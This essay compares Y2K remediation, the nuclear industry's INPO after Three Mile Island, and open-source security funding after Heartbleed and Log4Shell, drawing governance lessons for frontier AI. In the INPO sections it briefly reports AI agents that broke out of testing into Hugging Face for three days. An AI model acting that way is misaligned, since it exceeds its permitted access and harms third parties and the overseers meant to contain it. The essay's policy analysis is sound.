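Koskinen believes that the Act freed up the flow of information. He had lobbied for it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he was also the person the industries had complained to.

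### Why companies acted

Much of the pressure on companies to pay for repairs came from auditors. By 1997, Thomas writes, most audit firms had warned their clients that they would need proof that all critical systems would work through 2000. Without it, the auditors might not be able to approve accounts that assumed the business would continue. Companies then demanded assurances from their suppliers, so the pressure also reached companies that auditors hadn't warned.

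Regulators used powers they already had. A 1990s handbook on InformIT mentions a letter from the main regulator of national banks demanding that the banks prepare for Y2K. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about Y2K, and it took action against brokers that failed to report their readiness. Visa, a private company, prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the year 2000.

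Insurers could have added to the pressure by refusing to cover losses from Y2K, but there is little evidence of how much they mattered. The auditors and regulators were effective backstops because companies already needed their approval. They could act before anything failed, and nobody had to create a new authority.

### The cost and the failures

Nobody agreed on a method for counting the cost, so the estimates vary widely.

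| Source of estimate | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group | $150–225 billion | |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | | $200 billion, private sector only |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | $500 billion |

These figures overstate the cost of the repairs because they include spending on new equipment. Many organisations replaced old systems a few years earlier than they otherwise would have. Thomas adds that some suppliers pushed customers into unnecessary upgrades, even for equipment that contained no clock.

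The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures, but it couldn't verify each one or be sure that Y2K was the cause. The most serious American case was probably the loss of a military satellite intelligence system for several hours, which Thomas attributes to a faulty repair. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at some US airports. In eastern Russia, 8,900 people lost their heating when a boiler pump broke down. A bank's systems caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Engineers fixed most of the faults quickly, and the committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

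### Did the repairs work, or was the danger exaggerated?

Koskinen had predicted that if all went well, people would ask what the fuss had been about, and if it went badly, they would want to know who was in charge. By 4 January, Mexico's coordinator was already hearing that Y2K had been "much ado about nothing".

A quiet New Year in a country that had repaired its computers is weak evidence of whether the danger had been serious. Suppose a serious danger and a false alarm were equally likely beforehand. The chance of a quiet night might be 80% if the danger was serious and repairs were thorough, and 99% if it was a false alarm. A quiet night would then lower the probability that the danger was serious only from 50% to about 45%.

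If a country that made no repairs had no trouble, that would be much stronger evidence that the danger was small. Suppose a serious danger would have left such a country only a 10% chance of avoiding trouble. The probability that the danger was serious would then fall to about 9%. The dispute therefore depends largely on what happened in the countries that spent little, and on whether they had really left their computers unrepaired.

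The Cooperation Center compared 50 countries using a spending index adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Sweden's figure was $318 and Bulgaria's was $2, yet neither had a serious disruption. Analysts generally agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and those three countries also avoided disaster. These comparisons are the best evidence for the view that the danger was exaggerated.

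One explanation is that late starters could do the same work much more cheaply. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. A drop from $1.50 to three cents, for example, is a fiftyfold reduction. Sweden's index was 159 times Bulgaria's, so cheaper repairs could account for a large part of the gap but probably not all of it.

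Late starters also knew where to look for faults, because others had already tested most kinds of equipment. Multinational companies repaired their own systems in countries whose governments had done little. Where time ran out, operators switched to manual control or set their clocks back, which postponed the problem at almost no cost. Setting clocks back shows that these countries did more than their budgets suggest, but also that some of the expensive repairs elsewhere could have waited.

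In a January 2000 interview reproduced by the Co-Intelligence Institute, Koskinen gave another reason, that developing countries relied less on digital technology. This is true but doesn't explain the difference in the index, which already adjusts for the number of systems. The outcomes are also hard to compare because many governments reported nothing. The Senate committee's list has far more failures for Japan than for Bulgaria, but Japan had many more computers and made its institutions report every glitch.

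Comparing users of the same software avoids most of these problems. CyberCash, which made card payment software, offered shops a free upgrade, and some shops that didn't install it charged their customers twice. So the fault was real and the repair mattered. These shops had many angry customers but did not suffer a catastrophe.

The tests with clocks set forward are even better evidence, because engineers ran them on unrepaired systems before 1 January 2000. They show that many business and government systems would have failed. Banks and benefit offices could not have handled thousands of wrong calculations by hand for long.

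The fears about power stations and other infrastructure were much less accurate. Many concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside industrial equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. According to International Information Programs (2000), Bruce McConnell, the Cooperation Center's director, admitted that experts may have overestimated the danger to infrastructure "by a little bit". For embedded chips, he considerably understated the error, since the early estimate was at least 2,000 times the later one.

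The best-informed people had corrected much of this mistake before January 2000. In December 1999 the Cooperation Center was predicting only a moderate impact (Government Executive, 1999). Nobody could have known in 1998 that the chips were safe without paying to test them.

The repairs therefore probably prevented widespread failures in business and government software, but the warnings about infrastructure were exaggerated. The Senate committee judged the whole expense necessary. That was reasonable given what people knew in 1998, but it doesn't show that the United States needed to spend $100 billion rather than, say, $60 billion. Most of the effort's defenders had also worked on it. The dispute would be easier to settle if more organisations had published what their systems did before the repairs. Before adding a safeguard, AI developers could record what their models do without it and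 publish the results.

### What happened afterwards

The main bodies closed within the first three months of 2000. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. The President's Council watched for leap-day problems and then shut at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

Several people wanted to keep the contacts going. On a conference call on 4 January, national coordinators discussed using their network next to expand internet access. The World Bank's representative thought the proposal was unlikely to succeed as it stood, because many similar programmes already existed. The Senate committee recommended maintaining the partnerships between government and industry to protect computer networks from attack, and warned that dispersing the experts so quickly carried some risk.

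Closing the bodies was reasonable, since their problem was over and the monitoring centre had been expensive. But the international network had cost very little, and its members knew whom to call in more than 170 countries. In February 2000, while the Cooperation Center was preparing to close, attackers sent floods of traffic that disrupted websites used by millions of people.

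## The nuclear industry's institute after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry set up a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. Unlike the Y2K bodies, it is still running. The companies that own nuclear plants pay for it, and it inspects and grades their plants in private. People often propose it as a model for other dangerous industries, including AI.

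### The warning that didn't arrive

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency water. But the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the stuck valve after about 20 minutes, so this was a near miss. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw how much worse the mistake could be at full power and urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company hadn't done so by the time the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

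The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, criticised this failure to pass on the warning. It also concluded that obeying government rules wasn't enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. Pate quotes that finding in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* as part of the reason INPO exists.

A committee of the utilities recommended creating an institute to deal with the problems of plant operation, according to an account published by the National Academies. INPO's *our history* dates the institute's formal founding to December 1979, nine months after the accident.

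### Dues, inspections and grades

INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its annual budget is about $110 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. Its 22 members include every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies.

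Spread across 94 American reactors, the dues come to at most $1.2 million per reactor a year. INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO therefore pays for itself if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor every eight years. A utility may save more than it pays in dues whatever the other utilities do, which makes cooperation much easier than in the earlier example of a joint response team, where each AI company lost money by contributing.

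INPO checks each plant in a repeating cycle:

1. Staff follow the plant's operating data. One person watches about six plants and looks for early signs of decline.
2. A team visits about every two years. Full reviews, which alternate with smaller visits, have traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, some of them from other companies' plants. They watch people work and test control-room crews on simulated emergencies.
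3. The team scores the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 and explains the result to the utility's chief executive in person.
4. The company commits to corrections, and later teams check whether they worked.

Much of the inspectors' knowledge comes from the companies they inspect. Utilities lend employees to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected about 650 others to join short visits in 2025. The companies benefit too, because their staff return with ideas from other plants.

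INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the grades to a 1983 workshop for chief executives. A grade of 5 means the margin of safety is substantially reduced, and by 2007 no plant had received one for over a decade. INPO gives the detailed report only to the company, but Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes a conference of utility chief executives at which all the plants receive grades. A plant manager may already know what is wrong but lack the money to fix it. The chief executive controls that money and won't want other chief executives to see that the company has the worst plant.

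Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, the main independent study of INPO, and found that INPO worked mostly through this kind of peer pressure. But INPO took a while to establish its authority. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed it and gave it more power.

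INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes. Members must file the most urgent reports within six business days, and others within 30 or 90 days. INPO analyses them and sends the lessons to every plant. Some of INPO's own reports contain recommendations that members must follow, and inspectors later check that they have. Under this system, Three Mile Island's operators would probably have heard about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse long before their own valve failed.

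But this system is for learning between emergencies. OpenAI's agents spent three days inside Hugging Face, so a report after six business days would have come too late to stop them. Such a report could still have been useful after the near misses in May and June.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, then run by Philadelphia Electric, shows what INPO could and couldn't do on its own. According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, an INPO evaluation in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 a government inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

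The company didn't fix this. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had identified the decline 27 months earlier.

In early 1988 INPO sent Philadelphia Electric a harsh assessment of its management, and the chief executive and the president soon left. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) appears to refer to this case when it cites Rees for the claim that INPO had two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. New managers retrained the operators and reorganised the plant, and the NRC let it restart in 1989.

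INPO noticed the decline early and understood that senior managers were at fault as well as a few tired operators. But for more than two years its private criticism failed to change the company's behaviour. Only the regulator could stop the reactors, and once it did, the company could no longer ignore INPO.

### The regulator, the insurer and the other hostages

INPO is careful to keep its distance from the NRC, but the two rely on each other. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects and accepts INPO's system for accrediting training programmes. If INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the company, which should report it to the NRC. If the company doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

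INPO can also go past a plant manager to the chief executive, then to the company's board, and finally suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

Most of the nuclear industry buys cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. Trout explains that a company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. NEIL also reads INPO's inspection reports, and a plant's rating affects its premium. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for damage to their own plants, so although INPO's dues are legally voluntary, a company that left might soon struggle to keep its reactors running.

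The members also had a reason to want INPO to be strict, because after Three Mile Island they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every plant, including the well-run ones. Rees's title, "hostages of each other", refers to this shared risk. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill likewise wrote that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its "lowest-performing members".

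But operators had this shared interest before 1979 and didn't create INPO. Trout notes that since 1975 American law had required all reactor operators to contribute to the costs of a very large accident at any one of them. This gave them a financial reason to watch each other, but they didn't act on it until the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island pushed them to.

Insurance alone hadn't been enough either, since Three Mile Island had liability cover from a different group of insurers at the time of the accident. Trout thinks a mutual may be better than an ordinary insurer at solving this kind of collective problem, because its customers bear each other's losses. That is plausible, but INPO, NEIL and tougher regulation all arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell how much the mutual contributed.

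### How much safer did plants become?

American nuclear plants have clearly improved since INPO began. The table's figures for the early 1980s and 2007 come from INPO. The capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. A scram is an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 | More recently |
|---|---|---|---|
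| Capacity factor | 63% | Above 91% | 92.7% in 2025 |
| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants | Two record-low years, then a rise in late 2023 and early 2024 |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | A seventh of the 1980s level | Near an all-time low |
| Industrial accident rate | High | A seventh of the 1980s level | Near an all-time low |

The 2025 capacity factor comes from slides by the Washington Public Ports Association (2026), which cite federal statistics. The other recent entries are from INPO's chapter in the national report.

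A high capacity factor is only indirect evidence of safety. A plant that breaks down less often will run for more of the year, but so will one whose managers put off a necessary repair. Fewer scrams are better evidence, since each scram means something went wrong. Neither is much help in estimating the chance of a meltdown, which is too low to measure by counting accidents.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies improved their equipment and training to comply. In the 1990s many states deregulated their electricity markets. Owners could then earn more by keeping reactors running, and larger companies bought plants from smaller ones. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Several weak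 plants also closed, which raised the industry's average.

All the companies joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, which makes these causes harder to separate. Camacho mentions research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model's results depend on its assumptions, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with real plants would be.

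Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom case make it likely that INPO did some good. It found problems that companies had missed or tolerated, and it sent lessons to plants that would otherwise have had to learn them from their own accidents. I put less weight on the industry's averages, most of which might have improved without INPO.

### Secrecy and the hole at Davis-Besse

INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. As a result, someone who lives beside a reactor can't find out whether INPO gave it a 1 or a 4. INPO also expects its members to avoid using its documents in lawsuits. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC to release INPO reports that it held. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret.

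The argument for confidentiality is good, because an operator is more likely to admit a mistake to a visiting colleague if the admission won't appear in a newspaper. INPO's secrecy would be much harder to accept if the public couldn't read the inspection findings that the NRC publishes.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to check INPO's claims about its success. INPO aims to halve the number of consequential events by 2030, because it regards them as precursors of more serious ones. In the chapter it dated January 2025, it called this goal "challenging". A year later, in an interview by Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place said that the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders don't have the figures. INPO could publish industry totals without embarrassing any particular plant.

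Fear of public anger makes members watch each other, but it also gives them a reason to hide problems. Three Mile Island's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox after the accident, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge in court. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, which they abruptly did.

The public has no seat on INPO's board. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work but can only advise. Plant workers and people who live near reactors might ask different questions from utility executives, and giving them a few board seats wouldn't require INPO to publish its reports.

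The most serious objection is that INPO failed to prevent a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse, the same plant whose warning in 1977 had not reached the people who needed it. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had taken years, and the plant's owner had seen signs of the leak but had not understood them.

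The hole grew even though INPO had standards, trained inspectors and the attention of chief executives. INPO had been inspecting plants about every two years throughout this time, and so had the NRC's own inspectors. The whole system failed, including the NRC, which had let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which it had wanted such reactors inspected.

INPO later called the discovery a "defining moment". It told every plant to study the case, regularly assess how seriously its staff took safety, and investigate any abnormal sign that nobody could readily explain. It then checked that they had done so. This was the right response, but as in 1979, the industry learned after something had gone badly wrong.

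### Newcomers and fewer inspections

INPO now has to persuade companies that didn't go through Three Mile Island to join. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

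The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify many of the agency's changes, and he considers INPO's reviews far more intrusive than the NRC's. He was working at INPO, on loan from a utility, when President Trump nominated him to the commission.

He may be right about the reviews. But Peach Bottom suggests that companies listen to INPO partly because the NRC can shut down their plants. If the NRC does less because INPO is strong, companies may have less reason to listen to INPO.

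### Where frontier AI differs

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on AI liability, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. AI developers share a reputation, as nuclear utilities did. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australian legislators questioned Anthropic as well. But the intrusion was more like the 1977 Davis-Besse incident than Three Mile Island, because it did limited damage and showed that something worse could happen. The nuclear industry didn't create INPO until after Three Mile Island.

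AI developers also compete for the same customers. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by showing its control room to an engineer from Pennsylvania. If a competitor's engineers inspected Alder, the hypothetical AI developer, they might learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Some utilities have since begun to compete and still share safety information, so competition needn't destroy a body like INPO, but it may make one harder to start. INPO already has to negotiate confidentiality agreements with new reactor companies that want to protect their designs.

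Peer inspection in AI could start with safety practices that reveal few secrets. A visiting team could check how Alder isolates its test agents, who is allowed to stop a test, and whether a serious alert reaches anyone on a Sunday. It wouldn't need to see how Alder trains its models. Those checks would have been directly relevant to OpenAI's failures in May and June.

No insurer has the power over AI developers that NEIL has over reactor owners. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that one will emerge unless the law requires developers to insure against catastrophes. He would encourage them to form a mutual and forbid them from meeting the requirement with an insurer they own outright. His employer might gain from such a law, but the reasoning is sound, because a rich developer can go without insurance and a reactor owner can't. Trout estimates that commercial insurers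 could cover at most about $20 billion, and the worst AI accidents might cost far more.

The biggest difference is that no American agency licenses frontier models. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could block a model, but it doesn't regularly inspect developers or decide whether they may operate. If an AI version of INPO found problems like Peach Bottom's at a developer, it could complain to the chief executive and perhaps expel the company, which could then keep operating as before. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members don't have to share what they find, has even less power.

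Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, wanted the oil industry to have a body like INPO, but one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). For AI, a modest form of that backing would be a law that lets a public authority suspend a developer's riskiest tests when peer inspectors report a serious fault and the developer doesn't fix it. The inspectors could still keep most of their findings private, and developers would have a reason to fix faults when inspectors first raise them.

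## Open-source security after Heartbleed

INPO has had steady funding since 1979, partly because a utility that left might lose its insurance. Companies that use open-source software face no similar pressure to fund its security. They pay voluntarily, and since 2014 they have made large joint pledges after alarming flaws were found. Their record is evidence of what happens to commercial funding when attention moves elsewhere.

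### A small team behind much of the web

OpenSSL is a free library of code that encrypts internet traffic, for example between a bank and a customer's browser. On 7 April 2014, its developers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable, and found that at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites were. OpenSSL was also the standard encryption library on Android phones.

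A computer can test a connection by sending a short message and stating its length, and the other computer sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was about 64,000 letters long, and get back the letter along with whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret keys. Released versions of OpenSSL had contained this mistake for two years.

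Very few people maintained OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that it had no full-time developers and almost 1,500 unaddressed issues. Techdirt's *The World's Email Encryption Software Relies On One Guy* reports that it had four programmers, one of whom called the work his full-time job.

OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, which ACM Queue estimated would buy 20 hours of a good programmer's time. Its foundation also earned money from consulting, though never as much as $1 million a year. Customers mostly paid for features they wanted, and hardly anyone paid for a review of old code. The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to work on, so it was short of qualified people as well as money.

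### Who heard first

Several companies learned about Heartbleed before the people who could fix it for everyone. Most of the dates below come from Durumeric and colleagues.

| Date in 2014 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| By 21 March | Google, which repaired its own servers |
| By 31 March | CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites |
| 1 April | OpenSSL's developers, from Google |
| 2 or 3 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish company that found the flaw independently and told Finland's cyber security centre |
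| By 4 April | Akamai, another carrier of web traffic |
| 6–7 April | Red Hat and a few other distributors of Linux |
| 7 April | The public |

Facebook also had early warning. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* lists Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Australia's computer emergency team among those who didn't. People close to the companies thought Facebook and CloudFlare had heard early because they regularly talked to Google's security engineers.

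Google didn't warn the US government either, according to Nextgov's *Google Knew About Heartbleed and Didn’t Tell the Government* (2014). In the White House's *Heartbleed*, an official denied any earlier knowledge of the flaw. According to a message on the Openwall list, the Finnish agency asked CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, for a reference number for "a critical issue in OpenSSL" but gave it no details.

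Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, defended Google for fixing its own servers first and thought larger groups always leak. That is a good reason to tell few people, but it doesn't justify telling other companies before OpenSSL, whose developers had to release the fix. An academic quoted by the Illawarra Mercury called Google's conduct "quite unethical". That may be too harsh, since Google reported the flaw within weeks and had no duty to look for it.

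Some organisations learned of Heartbleed before others, and this mattered most after the public announcement. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of attacks before the announcement in traffic from four sites, but attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within 24 hours of it. Some of Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish agency suggested telling software vendors beforehand that something major was coming on 7 April, so they could have staff ready. Such a warning would reveal much less than sharing the details of the flaw.

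Even after weeks of publicity, many operators hadn't repaired their servers. In an experiment covering about 150,000 vulnerable machines, Durumeric and colleagues notified operators in two waves so that they could compare those who had received a notice with those who hadn't yet. Notices increased patching by 47%, which is good evidence that contacting affected parties directly helps even when the danger has been in the news for weeks.

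### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) 17 days after the disclosure. It asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years, according to eWEEK. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, initially promised at least $3.9 million between them, Ars Technica reported.

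By 30 May, the Core Infrastructure Initiative's funding had reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). That equals three years of payments from 18 companies, so most of it was probably pledged but not yet paid. Nine months later the total was only $5.5 million, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation Invests $452,000 in Open Source Security Projects*. If both figures count the same thing, companies had committed about 98% of the later total within eight weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure.

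Each donor also got a seat on the committee that chose projects. The Linux Foundation's *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative* explains that an advisory board of outside experts would help the committee decide. The Linux Foundation (2014) named three projects for the first round:

- OpenSSL
- OpenSSH, which lets administrators log in to distant computers securely
- the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement

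CII partly kept its promise to look for needy projects before they caused a crisis. In June 2015 it announced $452,000 for three less famous projects. One built automated tests, and another used random input to search programs for flaws. The third, Reproducible Builds, helps people check that a finished program matches its published source code.

### What the money changed at OpenSSL

CII paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years and for a security audit. Donations paid for two more developers. CII also paid for the team's first in-person meeting in 15 years, where they drafted rules for handling flaws and releasing new versions.

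Walden found large improvements in OpenSSL after Heartbleed. From 2014 to 2016 people reported 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. Over the next three years they reported 22, with lower average severity. The code was still getting simpler at the end of 2019, so most of the improvement had outlasted the initial attention.

CII can't take all the credit for OpenSSL's improvement. Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, and the number of people who had contributed code rose from 51 in the 16 years before the flaw to 554 in the next five and a half. About 60% of the newcomers contributed only once. Google's free testing service also found nine of the 16 flaws with a reported discovery method. But volunteers don't usually pay for meetings or spend months rewriting old code, so CII's money probably helped.

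OpenSSL (2023) describes CII's support as a short-term measure. The OpenSSL project's other sponsors gave too little, and too irregularly, for it to hire anyone. Since 2020 the project has earned most of its income from support contracts, and by August 2023 just over 70 of these were paying for eight full-time staff. Some customers want fixes for old versions, and others want help getting their products certified to a US government encryption standard.

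Support contracts largely avoid the free-rider problem in the earlier example of a joint response team, because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get the service. But they work only for projects whose users need support, and a small library that does one job and rarely changes has few such users.

### From CII to a foundation with dues

In August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged CII into the new Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The Linux Foundation's *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020) names GitHub and Google among the founding board members. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) explains that several groups were working on the same problem and could make progress more easily together.

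OpenSSF would also charge membership dues, whereas CII had depended largely on grants, according to Vumetric's *Linux Foundation rolls bunch of overlapping groups into one* (2020). A company usually keeps paying dues until it decides to stop, but a grant ends unless someone in the company argues for a new one. The original three-year pledges would have run out in 2017, which probably weakened CII, but the merger alone doesn't prove it was short of money.

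### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Programs written in Java use Log4j to keep records of what they do. If a program recorded specially written text, such as a username, Log4j could treat it as an instruction to fetch and run an attacker's code.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw privately to Log4j's volunteer maintainers in November. China's industry ministry later suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it hadn't told the ministry promptly. In 2014, by contrast, critics had complained that Google told OpenSSL about Heartbleed too late.

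The White House met with companies and open-source groups on 13 January 2022. At a second summit, on 12 May, OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan. VentureBeat's *How much will it cost to secure open source software* puts the cost at $147.9 million over two years. Developer training alone would cost $4.5 million in the first year, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenSSF Seeks $150M+ to Address Open Source Software Security* (2022). The plan also called for yearly reviews of up to 200 important components and a team of experts who could help a project during an emergency.

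The Linux Foundation (2022) announced that Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware had together pledged over $30 million, about a fifth of the plan's cost. Less than a year later, OpenSSF's head, Brian Behlendorf, said the companies hadn't handed over cash. In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), he said that experts had written the plan in about three weeks and compared it to an entrepreneur's first business plan. He had hoped insurers would contribute, but those deals take a long time.

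Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, raised $7.5 million in 2022. Its Alpha side gave about $2 million that year to organisations such as the Python Software Foundation to build up their security teams. Its Omega side was meant to scan 10,000 projects for flaws. In May 2023 the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members, Veteran Cybersecurity Expert as General Manager* announced another $5 million for Alpha-Omega from Microsoft and Google.

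By 2025 the wider effort had slowed. Aeva Black, who had led open-source security at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after the May summit, and Black said several companies then moved developers from open-source security to AI. Microsoft didn't dispute this account but said it was still deeply involved. Google said it was still investing substantially.

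Government attention fell too. Black thought CISA's encouragement had helped security staff persuade their employers to keep their promises, but cuts and departures under President Trump largely ended that work. In August 2024, the Biden administration had promised $11 million for open-source security, but Black said the government wasn't following through. CISA denied losing interest and said it remained "laser-focused" on the subject.

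### Attention and funding compared

| Year | Event | Main corporate pledge | Known spending | Two or three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Heartbleed | About $5.4 million, mostly over three years | Two OpenSSL developers for three years; an audit; $452,000 for three projects in 2015; other grants | The two salaries ended, but OpenSSL's code stayed better |
| 2021 | Log4Shell | More than $30 million in 2022, towards a plan costing $147.9 million | About $2 million in Alpha grants in 2022; other projects | By 2025, less had arrived than companies promised, according to Black |
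| 2026 | A surge in flaws found with AI | $12.5 million in March | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

The figures in this table are too incomplete to calculate the percentage of promises kept. Neither Black nor Behlendorf gave a figure for how much of the $30 million companies paid. Part of the pledge was for staff and services, which are hard to check because a company might count people who would have done the same work anyway. Amazon's David Nalley said in 2025 that his company was investing more than it had after Log4Shell, so the decline wasn't the same everywhere.

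Donated money can also go unspent. The Linux Foundation's *Secure Open Source (SOS)* is a public ledger for a scheme that rewards developers for security improvements. Google gave the scheme $1 million, but the ledger lists only about $155,000 in spending and a balance of $571,000. (It also lists a second donation total of $726,000, so its figures don't agree.) It can take longer to find projects that need the work, and people who can do it, than to raise money from a worried company.

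### Do companies fund what they use?

Critics of commercial funding often claim that it follows visible crises and goes to the projects donors use. The evidence that it follows crises is strong. Hardly any company had donated to OpenSSL before Heartbleed, and nearly all of CII's money came in the weeks after it. The pledges after Log4Shell, another famous flaw, also came within six months.

The second half is harder to test because the projects most important to the public are often also important to donors. Email encryption is a better test because it matters a great deal to journalists and their sources but less to most companies. Werner Koch maintained GnuPG, the program behind most popular email encryption tools, almost alone, and by early 2015 he was running out of money. Enigmail, which was built on GnuPG, received about $1,000 a year in donations.

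Koch's case mostly supports the claim about visibility. After a news article described his finances, donations poured in, and Facebook and the payments company Stripe each promised him $50,000 a year. But CII had awarded him $60,000 the week before, which shows that a standing fund with expert advisers can sometimes find a project before the press does.

XZ Utils is evidence against the idea that companies fund the software they use. Nearly every Linux system includes this compression software, so the large technology companies all depended on it. In 2022 it had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. That spring, while executives in Washington were discussing the $147.9 million plan, strangers on XZ's mailing list complained about his slow progress and pressed him to share control. Collin replied in June that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project".

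He eventually gave control to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its author take over servers through their remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March because logins were taking half a second too long, before most widely used versions of Linux had adopted the new release.

Companies therefore did not pay for a project just because they used it. It seems that someone also had to notice that the project was in trouble. A salary might have made Collin harder to pressure, but the attacker was offering him free labour, so a second trusted maintainer would probably have protected XZ better.

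Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, credits the agency's outreach after Log4Shell with helping people reach each other quickly during the XZ emergency. Such contacts cost far less than the plan's $147.9 million, but they depend on people staying in their jobs, and by 2025 Cable and many of his colleagues had left CISA.

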